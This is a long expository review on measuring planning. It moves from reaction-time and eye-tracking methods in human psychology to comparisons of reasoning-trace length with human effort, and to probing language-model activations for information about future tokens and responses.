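In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Frans Donders compared tasks that seemed to differ by one mental step. In a simple task, a person presses a key whenever a light comes on. In a discrimination task, the light may be red or green and the person presses only for red. In a choice task, the person presses one key for red and another for green. Suppose the average times are 220, 260 and 310 milliseconds. Subtracting each time from the next gives 40 milliseconds for telling the colours apart and 50 for choosing between the keys. In one of Donders's own experiments, people took about a fifteenth of a second longer to respond to a stimulus on one foot when they didn't know in advance which foot would be stimulated.

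Townsend explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990) that the method assumes a researcher can add a mental process to a task or remove it. The subtraction also requires the other stages to stay exactly the same, which is doubtful even for the coloured lights. Someone with only one key can get a finger ready before the light appears, but someone with two keys can't fully prepare either response. Pressing the key may therefore also take longer with two keys, and the 50 milliseconds would include some of that delay. According to Sanders's *Reaction processes*, psychologists realised only in the late 1960s that nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis.

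Planning is even harder to isolate in this way. A psychologist could measure how long people take to solve the Tower of Hanoi and subtract the time they need to copy the same moves from a list. But people can plan the next move while making the current one, and they may move more cautiously when solving than when copying. The difference in time would therefore leave out any planning done during a move and wrongly include the extra time spent moving cautiously.

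### Factors that add and factors that interact

Saul Sternberg's additive-factor method, introduced in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), keeps every stage in place and changes how long it takes. A researcher varies two features of a task, called factors, and checks whether the effect of one on the average response time stays the same when the other changes.

Suppose people see a digit that is either clear or blurred. In one condition they name it, and in the other they name the next digit up, so they answer "six" when shown a 5. The table gives two invented sets of response times in milliseconds.

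| Pattern | Task | Clear digit | Blurred digit | Cost of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Name the digit | 400 | 450 | 50 |
| Additive | Name the next digit | 500 | 550 | 50 |
| Interacting | Name the digit | 400 | 450 | 50 |
| Interacting | Name the next digit | 500 | 620 | 120 |

In the additive pattern, blurring adds 50 milliseconds under either rule. We would expect this if people first recognise the digit and then choose a response, with blurring slowing only the recognition and the harder rule slowing only the choice. In the interacting pattern, blurring adds more than twice as much time under the harder rule as under the easier one. Sternberg originally took this to mean that the two factors affect the same stage. Perhaps blurring leaves people unsure which digit they saw, which makes it harder to work out the next one.

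Additive effects are evidence for separate stages but don't prove that they exist. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, describes the inference as a test of a two-part hypothesis, that the processes run one after another and that each factor affects only one of them. Together these predict additivity, so finding it raises confidence in both.

Sternberg was defending the method against Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney, who had studied the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and are slower when the word names a different colour. Stafford and Gurney found that pale colours also slowed people down, and that this effect added to the effect of the word. They argued that a single process influenced by both factors could give this result. Sternberg replied that two stages would explain it, one for discriminating the colour and one for retrieving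 and saying its name. He also pointed out that Stafford and Gurney's simulation of a single process didn't produce additive effects. Additivity requires the delay from a mismatched word to be the same at every level of colour strength, but across the five levels simulated it was 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in arbitrary units.

### Different systems with the same times

Other alternatives really do produce additive averages. In an alternate-pathways model, people take one of two routes on each trial. If they take route A with probability $p$, the average time is

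$$\bar{T} = p\,T_A + (1-p)\,T_B.$$

If one factor lengthens only route A and another lengthens only route B, their effects on this average will be additive, even though nobody goes through A and B in sequence.

James McClelland's 1979 cascade model drops a different assumption of stage models, that each process waits for the previous one to finish. Instead, each process continuously passes on partial results, so later processes start before earlier ones finish. A person could start choosing a response while still identifying the digit. F. Gregory Ashby showed in 1982 that a version of this model also predicts additive effects on average response times.

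Average times can't distinguish these models, but the spread of the times may help. If stages follow one another and their durations are independent, the variance of the total time is the sum of the stages' variances, so factors that affect different stages should also have additive effects on the variance. In the alternate-pathways model, these effects should not be additive, because the variance also depends on the difference between the two routes' average times, and slowing either route changes that difference. In 1993, Roberts and Sternberg used predictions of this kind to compare stage models with both alternatives on five data sets, and they could tell the models apart.

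Sternberg also points out that every rival model known to predict additivity still contains distinct processes, each affected by its own factor. Additive times are therefore good evidence that a task involves separate processes, but weaker evidence that they happen one after another.

Townsend studied this question of order. In an influential 1966 experiment, Sternberg had people search a memorised list for a given item, and their response times rose in a straight line as the list got longer. Many psychologists came to see such a line as a sign of serial search, in which people check one item after another. If each check takes 40 milliseconds, a serial search of four items takes 160. A parallel system that divides a fixed capacity among the items would check all four at once, each at a quarter of the speed, and would also finish after 160 milliseconds. The two systems take the same time for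 any number of items, so the straight line shows that capacity is limited but not whether the search is serial.

Even a parallel system with unlimited capacity can get slower as the list grows. If some checks take longer than others and the person must wait for all of them, a longer list is more likely to include an unusually slow one. Response times then rise by less with each added item. Response times that don't rise at all are strong evidence for parallel processing, so they are more informative than rising ones. Townsend complained that psychologists knew about these results but kept calling rising times serial for convenience, and that such conventions tend to become accepted facts.

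Interactions can also help show whether a response depends on both of two simultaneous processes or only one. Suppose each process takes 300 milliseconds, and a separate factor can slow each one to 400. If the person can respond only when both are finished, the response takes 400 milliseconds whether one process is slow or both are, so the combined effect of the two factors is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If the person can respond as soon as either process finishes, the response takes 300 milliseconds unless both are slow, so the combined effect is larger than the sum. Townsend and others proved that patterns like these hold for broad classes of models in which durations vary randomly. The proofs rely on assumptions, chiefly that each factor affects only one process, which is why Townsend recommended using several methods together.

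The same ambiguity affects planning. A chess player who takes twice as long over four candidate moves as over two may be examining them one at a time, or may be weighing them all at once with less attention for each. A good deal of timing data that looks like step-by-step search could therefore also fit a theory in which the brain settles on a whole sequence of actions in parallel.

### Stages in recordings of the brain

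A response time records when a process ended, but not the steps along the way. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp many times a second, can reveal some of those steps. In *Sequence models for by-trial decoding of cognitive strategies from neural data*, Den Otter, Weindel and colleagues (2025) reanalysed recordings from 20 people who judged which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. The instructions stressed speed in some blocks and accuracy in others. The researchers used a statistical method to find brief voltage patterns that recurred from trial to trial at varying moments, and to estimate how many occurred between the appearance of the patches and the key press. They found three when people were trying to be fast and four when they were trying to be accurate. They called the three encoding, decision and response, and the extra one, which came after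 the decision, confirmation.

This method assumes that every trial in a condition has the same number of steps, so den Otter and colleagues trained a neural network to detect the steps in individual trials. They also found signs of confirmation in some of the speed trials. People were more often correct on trials with stronger signs of confirmation, and more likely to show a second burst of activity in the hand muscles, which tends to accompany a change of mind. An average response time for the speed condition would have hidden this mixture of strategies.

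Den Otter and colleagues also divided the trials by how strongly the network had detected confirmation and repeated the original analysis on each group. The extra step appeared in the speed trials with the strongest signs of confirmation and disappeared from the accuracy trials with the weakest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had sorted the trials by that same pattern. The link with accuracy and the muscle activity are better evidence because they come from outside the EEG. The name "confirmation" is still an interpretation, based on when the pattern occurs and on earlier theory.

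These judgments are much simpler than planning a route or a chess move. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe studies of planning that decoded sequences of imagined states from people's brain activity. In some sequences, the steps were only 40 to 200 milliseconds apart. Slower simulation, at around 800 milliseconds per step, may be closer to what people experience as thinking ahead. Researchers don't yet know whether the fast and slow sequences play different roles in planning.

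### Tracing a plan before the first move

Some of the best-known evidence for human planning comes from people's choices, and it too has rival explanations. In the two-step task, a person makes a first choice that usually leads to one pair of options and occasionally to another, then chooses from that pair and may earn money. Suppose the person wins after reaching the less likely pair. Someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will make the same first choice again, while someone who plans will switch, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the winning option. People's choices show a mixture of both tendencies. But Kuperwajs and colleagues report that more sophisticated forms of learning from past rewards can produce choices that look like planning, and that a planner with mistaken beliefs about the task can look like someone who only repeats rewarded choices.

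Psychologists therefore look for signs of what happens before a choice, such as the pause before a chess move. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million online chess games. They estimated the benefit of thinking in each position by how much a chess program's choice of move improved when it ran a deep search instead of a shallow one, typically 15 moves deep instead of 1. Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, and stronger players adjusted their time more than weaker ones. So people tend to stop and think when it is likely to help, though we can't tell from the length of a pause how many moves ahead they looked.

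Another method is to hide information until people ask for it. A researcher can cover the rewards along several routes and let participants uncover them with a mouse. Their clicks show which possible futures they inspected, in what order, and when they stopped. In such tasks, people adapt their searches to the structure of the problem, roughly as an optimal planner would. However, participants have to plan by clicking, which may differ from how they would plan with everything in view.

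A person's first steps can also reveal how far ahead they looked. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, had people trace a path on a phone screen to collect every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. In the easy puzzles, going to the nearest gem each time was enough. In others this led to a dead end, and the player had to look up to eight gems ahead. The analysis covered 65 people who had attempted at least 80 of the 90 puzzles, and used only their moves before they first turned back. The researchers compared these moves with those of eight computer planners that looked between one and eight gems ahead. For each group of puzzles, the planner that best matched people's moves was the one that looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required.

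The time people spent viewing a puzzle did not vary significantly with the depth it required, so a researcher who relied on that time alone would have missed the difference. The comparison with the planners also has a weakness, because it was based on how many gems people collected before turning back. A planner could match people on that measure just by succeeding and failing on the same puzzles, even if it chose its path differently.

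### How many moves ahead people look

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to measure planning depth from behaviour. The study used a variant of tic-tac-toe on a board of four rows and nine columns, in which the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ possible unfinished positions, so nobody can search it exhaustively.

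They then built a computer model of a player. The model scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It explores the most promising continuation, scores the resulting positions, and re-evaluates which continuation is best. It drops low-scoring continuations and sometimes misses a pattern, as people do. The researchers adjusted these tendencies until the model's moves resembled a particular person's. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the model's search, counting both players' moves, so a depth of six means three moves by each side.

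In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8 percent of the moves that were not used to fit it. Versions without search predicted people's moves less well. A better test is whether a model fitted only to moves can predict other kinds of data. With an added rule for when to stop searching, the model's predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at an average of .35. In a separate experiment, ten people played in front of an eye tracker, and the squares they looked at correlated at .54 with the squares in the model's search. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that this correlation depended on branches that sometimes went as deep as seven moves, which suggests that people were not just looking at good squares without imagining a sequence of moves.

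Another 30 people played five sessions against the computer. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or roughly one move in total, even though they were playing faster by the end. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. According to the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of these points and overlooking fewer patterns for 46. The results were similar for 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, so practice seems to deepen planning outside the laboratory as well.

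Van Opheusden and colleagues also changed planning depth experimentally by giving players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Players' estimated depth rose with the time available, but they played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns. A researcher therefore can't infer depth just from how well someone plays.

The estimated depths are less certain than the changes in depth. The best-fitting depth for individual players was between four and six moves, more than the players suggested and more than some earlier studies found. The model stops searching at a random point, so it often continues after its choice is settled. A more sensible stopping rule lowers the estimated depth, but the effect of practice remains. Estimates for chess vary even more. Eluchans and colleagues cite classic studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another in which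 grandmasters averaged 13.8.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, a commentary on these results, take up an old dispute about whether experts search further or just recognise more. Van Opheusden and colleagues think the two are connected. Their experts were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to score positions, and a player who recognises these patterns faster can examine more positions in the same time. Search depth also depends on experience with the game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a version of the expert model, which searches about five moves deep, with a quicker and shallower simulation for people new to a game.

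### Finding a clock for a language model

Response times are much less useful for language models than for people. Each token takes one forward pass through the same number of layers, whether the next word is obvious or requires a difficult sum. Response time depends mostly on the hardware, the length of the text and how many other requests the computer is handling. Researchers therefore use two substitutes.

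One measure is the length of the chain of thought. Each extra token requires another forward pass, so a longer chain gives the model more sequential computation. This avoids part of Townsend's problem, because a model does write its tokens one after another. But the network also does a lot of computation in parallel within each pass, and the number of tokens doesn't measure what each pass accomplished.

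The other substitute is the layer at which an answer emerges. Researchers use the model's final step to convert the activations at every layer into token scores. They then find the earliest layer at which the eventual answer has the highest score and keeps it through the remaining layers. An answer that emerges at layer 10 of 26 would count as easier than one that emerges at layer 24. This measure works even when the model writes no reasoning. However, an early layer may already contain the answer in a form that the final step can't convert, so late emergence may reflect a change of format rather than extra thought. The scale is also short, because it can't exceed the number of layers in the network.

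Most comparisons between models and people have used the length of their reasoning. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model. They timed the people but counted the model's reasoning tokens, because processing time would have reflected the computer more than the problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. The seven kinds of problem included arithmetic, logic, intuitive reasoning and the ARC puzzles, in which one has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and apply it to a new grid.

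The model generally wrote more on problems that took people longer. Within tasks, the correlation averaged .57 and ranged from .34 to .89. When de Varda and colleagues compared task averages, the correlation was .97, with arithmetic the quickest for both and ARC the slowest. With only seven points, though, a couple of very easy or very hard tasks can greatly raise the correlation. The findings held up in five other open-weight models. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content* (2025) reports a similar relationship for content moderation decisions, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to choosing between possible explanations.

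### What the correlation means

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reviews the objections that soon followed this result. Vankov and colleagues noted that a reasoning model may write at length even about 2 + 2, and that changing a model's reasoning-effort setting made little difference to its accuracy on five of six tasks. They suspected that models had learned a wordy style. Dujmović compared the finding to a similarity between a bird and a car, which can behave alike in some ways without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were reporting a regularity that needed explaining and had not claimed that people and models use the same algorithm.

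Hu and Wang tested whether the correlation depends on the effort setting by running two open-weight OpenAI models at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks. The correlations with human times ranged from .24 to .91 depending on the task and model, but barely changed with the setting. Hu and Wang conclude that models learn during training how to distribute their reasoning. But the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, especially on arithmetic, and Hu and Wang had warned that they could learn little from a stable correlation if this happened. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

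Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are better evidence that the models were not simply being wordy. They compared easier and harder versions of sums, for example with two or three numbers to add, or with and without carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder version, just as people take longer over it. A general tendency to write at length would not produce this difference. Hu and Wang also stress that carrying had a statistically significant effect on people's times for sums in digits but not in words, and that the larger model showed the same pattern. This would be an interaction in Sternberg's terms, but a direct test of it would be more convincing, because one effect can be significant and another not without any reliable difference between the two.

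*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data and found a difference that the correlations do not show. On H-ARC, a collection of human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles, the trace lengths of five reasoning models correlated with human times at .16 to .30. These correlations are weak, with the human ordering of the puzzles accounting for about 3 to 9 percent of the variation in the models' ordering. DeepSeek-V3, which does not produce separate reasoning text, showed no such relationship (−.05).

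Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. Successful human attempts lasted about a quarter longer than failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about a quarter longer than their successful ones. Some people evidently gave up early, since the quickest quarter of failed human attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models tended to keep writing, and their failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful traces of the same length. To some extent, then, the same puzzles can be hard for people and models even though they respond differently when they get stuck.

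There are reasons to be cautious about generalising from this. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang could compare models that solved a puzzle with models that didn't, but not one model's good and bad attempts at the same puzzle. The four models with the most data failed on roughly 80 to 95 percent of the puzzles. The result went in the same direction for intuitive reasoning. On a relational-reasoning task, however, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, though each model made only five to eight errors there.

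Wang proposes testing whether the extra writing is useful by assigning token budgets at random and giving each model the same problem many times. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, long wrong answers may be a side effect of a policy that works on average. If accuracy levels off while the text keeps growing, the additional tokens contribute little.

### Why a longer trace is not a plan

Comparing tokens with seconds requires what psychologists call a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how a measurement in a model corresponds to one in people. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, argue that researchers should state and defend this assumption, because a model may match people well under one linking hypothesis and badly under another. For example, researchers can predict reading times from the probability a model assigns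 to each word. But larger models don't always predict them better, and probabilities from a middle layer sometimes match human responses more closely than those from the last layer.

Shah and colleagues warn that the length of a reasoning trace may reflect the format a user requested, or a style learned in training, as well as the difficulty of the problem. A model may also write its reasoning after the answer is already available in its activations, and the length would then be weak evidence of how it reached the answer. Different processes can also produce traces of the same length, just as they can produce the same response time.

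A basic check is whether the measure gives similar results after small changes to the question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a case in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. If rewording a puzzle changed the length of the reasoning as much as making the puzzle harder did, length would be a poor measure of difficulty.

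Even a perfect measure of effort would not show whether a model had planned. In the Game of 24, one model might decide at the start to make 8 and 3, then spend 300 tokens looking for a way to get them. Another might spend 300 tokens trying combinations until one worked. Their traces would be equally long, but only the first model would have set a goal and worked toward it. A third model might recognise the solution immediately and write one line.

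A line written toward a planned rhyme can be exactly as long as one whose rhyme the model found at the last moment, so planning can't always be inferred from output length. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, needed no additional tokens to have "rabbit" active at the line break of the carrot couplet.

Behaviour is more informative when the right early choice depends on something that comes much later. The star graphs that Xu and colleagues used have this property, and so do the gem puzzles, where a player who looks only at the nearest gem may set off in the wrong direction. Researchers could design similar tests for longer texts by changing a requirement near the end and checking whether the model changes its opening steps. However, a model trained on many such problems might pass by recognising what kind of opening they need, and its answers would look the same as those of a model that had planned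 ahead.

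## Can a model's future output be read from its activations?

The length of an output is weak evidence of whether the model planned it. A more direct approach is to look in the activations for information about a later word, or about some property of the coming response, before the model has written it. Researchers usually do this with probes. Since 2023 they have found a good deal of such information, but they disagree about whether it amounts to planning.

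### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations at one point in a text contain information about the token five places later. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on several thousand texts and save the activations at one layer and one position in each.
2. Let the model continue each text and note the token it writes five places later. This token is the label.
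3. Divide the examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set, for instance in the proportions 60:20:20.
4. Adjust the probe until it predicts the labels in the training set as well as it can. The language model itself doesn't change.
5. Use the validation set to choose between versions of the probe, such as probes for different layers, and measure the accuracy of the chosen one on the test set.

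The simplest probe is linear. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, the probe computes

$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the activations and adding that token's entry in $\mathbf{b}$ gives the token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to make the correct tokens more probable. To predict a number, such as the length of a response, researchers leave out the softmax and train the probe to minimize its error.

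A linear probe only takes weighted sums, so it can do little computation of its own. Some researchers instead use a small neural network with a layer of intermediate units. This network can find information in more complicated forms, but it can also do more of the computation itself.

### Reading the next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how well the activations at a single token can be used to predict the tokens after the next one. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model's next token is "New", and they tried to predict "York" from the activations at "in". Linear probes were less accurate than a method that copied the activations into a second run of the same model, after a short prompt trained to bring out the information. At its best, this method predicted later tokens with more than 48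 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for a bigram baseline, which guesses each token from the one before it.

The second run also received the tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it predicted "York", and its remaining layers could have computed part of the prediction. The method was also far more accurate on predictable text. Its accuracy was 26 percent where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30 percent, and 95 percent where that confidence was above 90 percent. Pal and colleagues did not describe these results as planning.

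A model's activations could contain information about later tokens for two reasons, which *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. Breadcrumbs are features the model computes for the next token that happen to help later as well. In a report on a football match, for example, a representation of the topic helps to predict both the next word and a word ten places later.

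To separate the two, Wu and colleagues used "myopic" training. In ordinary training, an error at one token also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens that fed into the prediction. Myopic training blocks this adjustment. A myopic model can still use whatever information is available at earlier positions, but it isn't trained to compute anything there for later use. If it does worse than an ordinary model, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

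They first tried this on an artificial task. At each position $n$ a small network receives a random number $x_n$ and usually has to repeat it. With probability $p$, however, it must instead output

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}),$$

a sum over the previous ten numbers. Computing the sine of a number when it arrives doesn't help with the current answer, but it saves the network from having to compute ten sines at once later. Ordinary networks learned to do this even when $p$ was 0.01, so that about 90 percent of the sines were never needed. Their losses, a measure of error, stayed below 0.1. Myopic networks had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and a network that always answered zero would have scored 1.26.

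The probes in this experiment are unusually good evidence because a linear probe can't compute $\sin(10x)$ from $x$. The network must have computed the sine for the probe to recover it from the activations.

Pre-caching mattered much less for ordinary language. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a version that could not see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of seeing earlier text. In a second set of models, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, though the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters.

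Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) added a third reason, which they called circuit sharing, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful at one position may also appear at positions where it isn't. They also found a larger role for pre-caching than Wu and colleagues had. Tiny models trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53 after normal training and 3.29 after myopic training, although both kinds of model represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well.

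However, pre-caching apparently didn't explain why future tokens were readable. In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The maps relied less on features that mattered mainly for later tokens. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning. But the result is an average over general text, and a model that plans only occasionally, such as when writing verse, could produce the same average. A network may also prepare something other than a future token, as the sines show, and a probe for future tokens could easily miss it.

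### Reading properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the response:

- its length;
- the number of reasoning steps in the solution to a maths problem;
- which animal would appear in a story;
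- which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning;
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct;
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly.

The probes were small networks, and the main experiments covered four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each tested before and after training to follow instructions. The probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks. For length and number of reasoning steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the actual values in the instruction-trained models and more weakly in the models without that training. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less well, so they had learned more than the quirks of one set of prompts. Accuracy stopped improving once the probes had a few dozen intermediate units, which suggests the information was fairly easy to extract.

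Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt. *LARFT* (2026), which probes activations at the first generated token, similarly treats a high correlation with the final length as a sign that the model has implicitly decided how much to write. But a prompt can make a response predictable without any plan. Anyone can guess that "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" will get a longer answer than a request for the capital of France. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), which applies probes during a chain of thought, warns that features of the task can confound such predictions. As with Nisbett and Wilson's observer control, a probe should do better than a predictor that has seen only the prompt, which is a much stronger comparison than random guessing.

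Dong and colleagues also asked models to estimate the length of their own answers. The instruction-trained models did far worse than the probes, and the estimates from models without instruction training barely correlated with the real lengths. Dong and colleagues interpreted this as a gap between what models plan and what they are aware of planning. The probes may also have done better because they had trained on a large set of measured responses, while the models had seen a few examples at most.

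Probes for the animal and for the correctness of an answer were accurate early in the response, less accurate in the middle, and accurate again near the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model first outlines the response, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the overall plan. But they trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have dipped only because later activations encoded the same information differently. The recovery is unsurprising, since the text written by then often reveals the answer.

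Hanna and Ameisen tested the claim about animals by intervening. They gave several Qwen-3 models and Llama-3 8B, one of the models in the original study, the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer, similar to what Dong and colleagues had found.

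They then paired prompts that had led to different animals and copied the last token's activations at every layer from one prompt into the other. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. Every model they patched did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and usually the original animal didn't change.

This is good evidence that the activations Dong and colleagues probed did not determine the choice of animal. It doesn't rule out a plan at other positions, because the patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model could have stored its choice at an earlier token, or chosen later based on the first sentence of the story. Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that there was much to plan. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

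### How a successful probe can mislead

A probe may solve the task itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property computable from the input. If the activations represent a multiple-choice question in enough detail, such a probe might learn to answer it, even if the model has not yet worked out the answer.

A probe can predict a model's later output from its activations even when the model has no plan, because text has regularities. If the first sentence of a story mentions a pond, a probe can predict a frog or a duck just by detecting the pond. A model's own output can also become more regular as it goes on. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had two models generate random samples and predicted future tokens from their activations. The predictions improved greatly as the output accumulated,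 eventually explaining nearly 80 percent of the variance for a Llama model and almost all of it for a Qwen model. The paper attributes this to the models increasingly following a plan inferred from the context, but the predictions could also improve without a plan if the sequence became more predictable.

Finally, the model may never use the information a probe finds, as probably happened with the animals. Researchers have several standard checks for the other two problems.

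| Check | What the researcher does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same throughout, and trains a similar probe to predict it | The probe is powerful enough to memorise the answers |
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the real labels at random among the examples | A flaw in the experiment produces high scores by itself |
| Frequency baseline | Guesses the most common outcomes, or predicts each token from the previous one | Common words or pairs of words explain the score |
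| Text-only baseline | Trains a classifier on the wording of the prompt | The prompt gives the outcome away |
| Unrelated positions or texts | Trains the same probe where no plan should exist | The information is available everywhere |

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that they subtract a probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and call the difference selectivity. A probe that scores 90 percent on the real task and 85 percent on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score is poor evidence about the activations. A probe that scores 80 percent on the real task and 30 percent on the control has a selectivity of 50 points, which is much stronger evidence.

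*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clear gap between probes trained on real labels and probes trained on shuffled ones. One of its tasks was parity, or tracking whether a count is odd or even, where guessing is right half the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 percent accuracy, while those trained on real labels scored at least 99.97 percent. The experiment used ten different shuffles, which is sensible because a probe trained on a single shuffle may score unusually high or low by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) goes further by comparing its results with the spread of the control scores as well as their average.

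Ma and Rui used ordinary text as a control for their rhyme probes. In all three models they tested, accuracy on this text fell steadily the further ahead the probes predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than guesses from overall token frequencies. If a probe can read a rhyme more than eight tokens ahead, general look-ahead is unlikely to explain the result.

Even with these checks, a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. A linear probe will miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and any probe will miss information at a position or layer that the researcher didn't examine.

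### Measuring shared information

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid probes that do their own work. They measured how much information the activations before the output share with the activations behind each later token. Their measure, mutual information, is

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The mutual information between $A$ and $B$ is zero when knowing $A$ doesn't help predict $B$, and it rises as the two become more closely related. A probe can predict a constant perfectly, even though a constant has zero mutual information with any other variable.

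Estimating this quantity requires counting how often each value of $A$ occurs with each value of $B$. Raw activations almost never repeat, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first compressed them. They trained a network called a VQ-VAE to replace a block of activations with one code from a fixed list, and to reconstruct the block from that code as accurately as possible. In the main experiments, the activations before the output became one of 256 codes, and the final-layer activations behind each generated token became one of 64.

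Ustaomeroglu and colleagues checked the method on artificial data for which they knew the true mutual information, and the codes ranked the cases correctly. But the compression discards a lot of information. On one task it reduced about 590,000 numbers to a single code, and the reconstruction error was about three-quarters the size of the original activations. They therefore compare values only within an experiment and don't treat any value as a score for planning.

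The researchers trained small models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on two artificial tasks. For each task, one version learned to predict the next token and another learned to predict several tokens at once. In the first task, the models continued strings of symbols from an invented grammar. The activations before the output shared the most information with the decision about the first new symbol, and only about a fifth as much with the decision ten symbols later. A model more than twice as large showed the same rapid decline. Ordinary probes on the larger model clearly beat chance only for the first symbol and showed no useful trend beyond it.

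In the second task, path-finding, the model received a shuffled list of connections between numbered points and had to write a route from point 1 to point 2, passing through two other points in the short version and four in the long one. Here the shared information did not decline steadily. In the short version, the activations before the output shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate point than with the choice of the first.

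Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person working backward from the goal, but note that the last intermediate point may simply be less uncertain. The design of the puzzles supports this simpler explanation. The goal always has exactly two neighbours, one on each of two correct routes, while the start has at least four in the short version. A model can therefore narrow the last intermediate point to two candidates by finding the goal in the list, without working out a route.

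Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used the two correct routes to look for alternatives that the model didn't choose. For puzzles the model had solved, they compared how much information the early activations shared with the unused correct route and with a decoy, a path of the same length that began at the start but never reached the goal. The routes had no intermediate points in common. A ratio above 1 means that the activations shared more information with the unused correct route than with the decoy.

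| Training | Ratio, short routes | Accuracy | Ratio, long routes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The models' activations apparently contained some information about correct answers that the models never gave. A planner that compares possible futures would need such information, but the experiment doesn't show that the models compared any. A model that had only identified the goal's neighbours would also have some information about the unused route and none about the decoy. The two correct routes were equally long and equally acceptable, so the task didn't favour either one.

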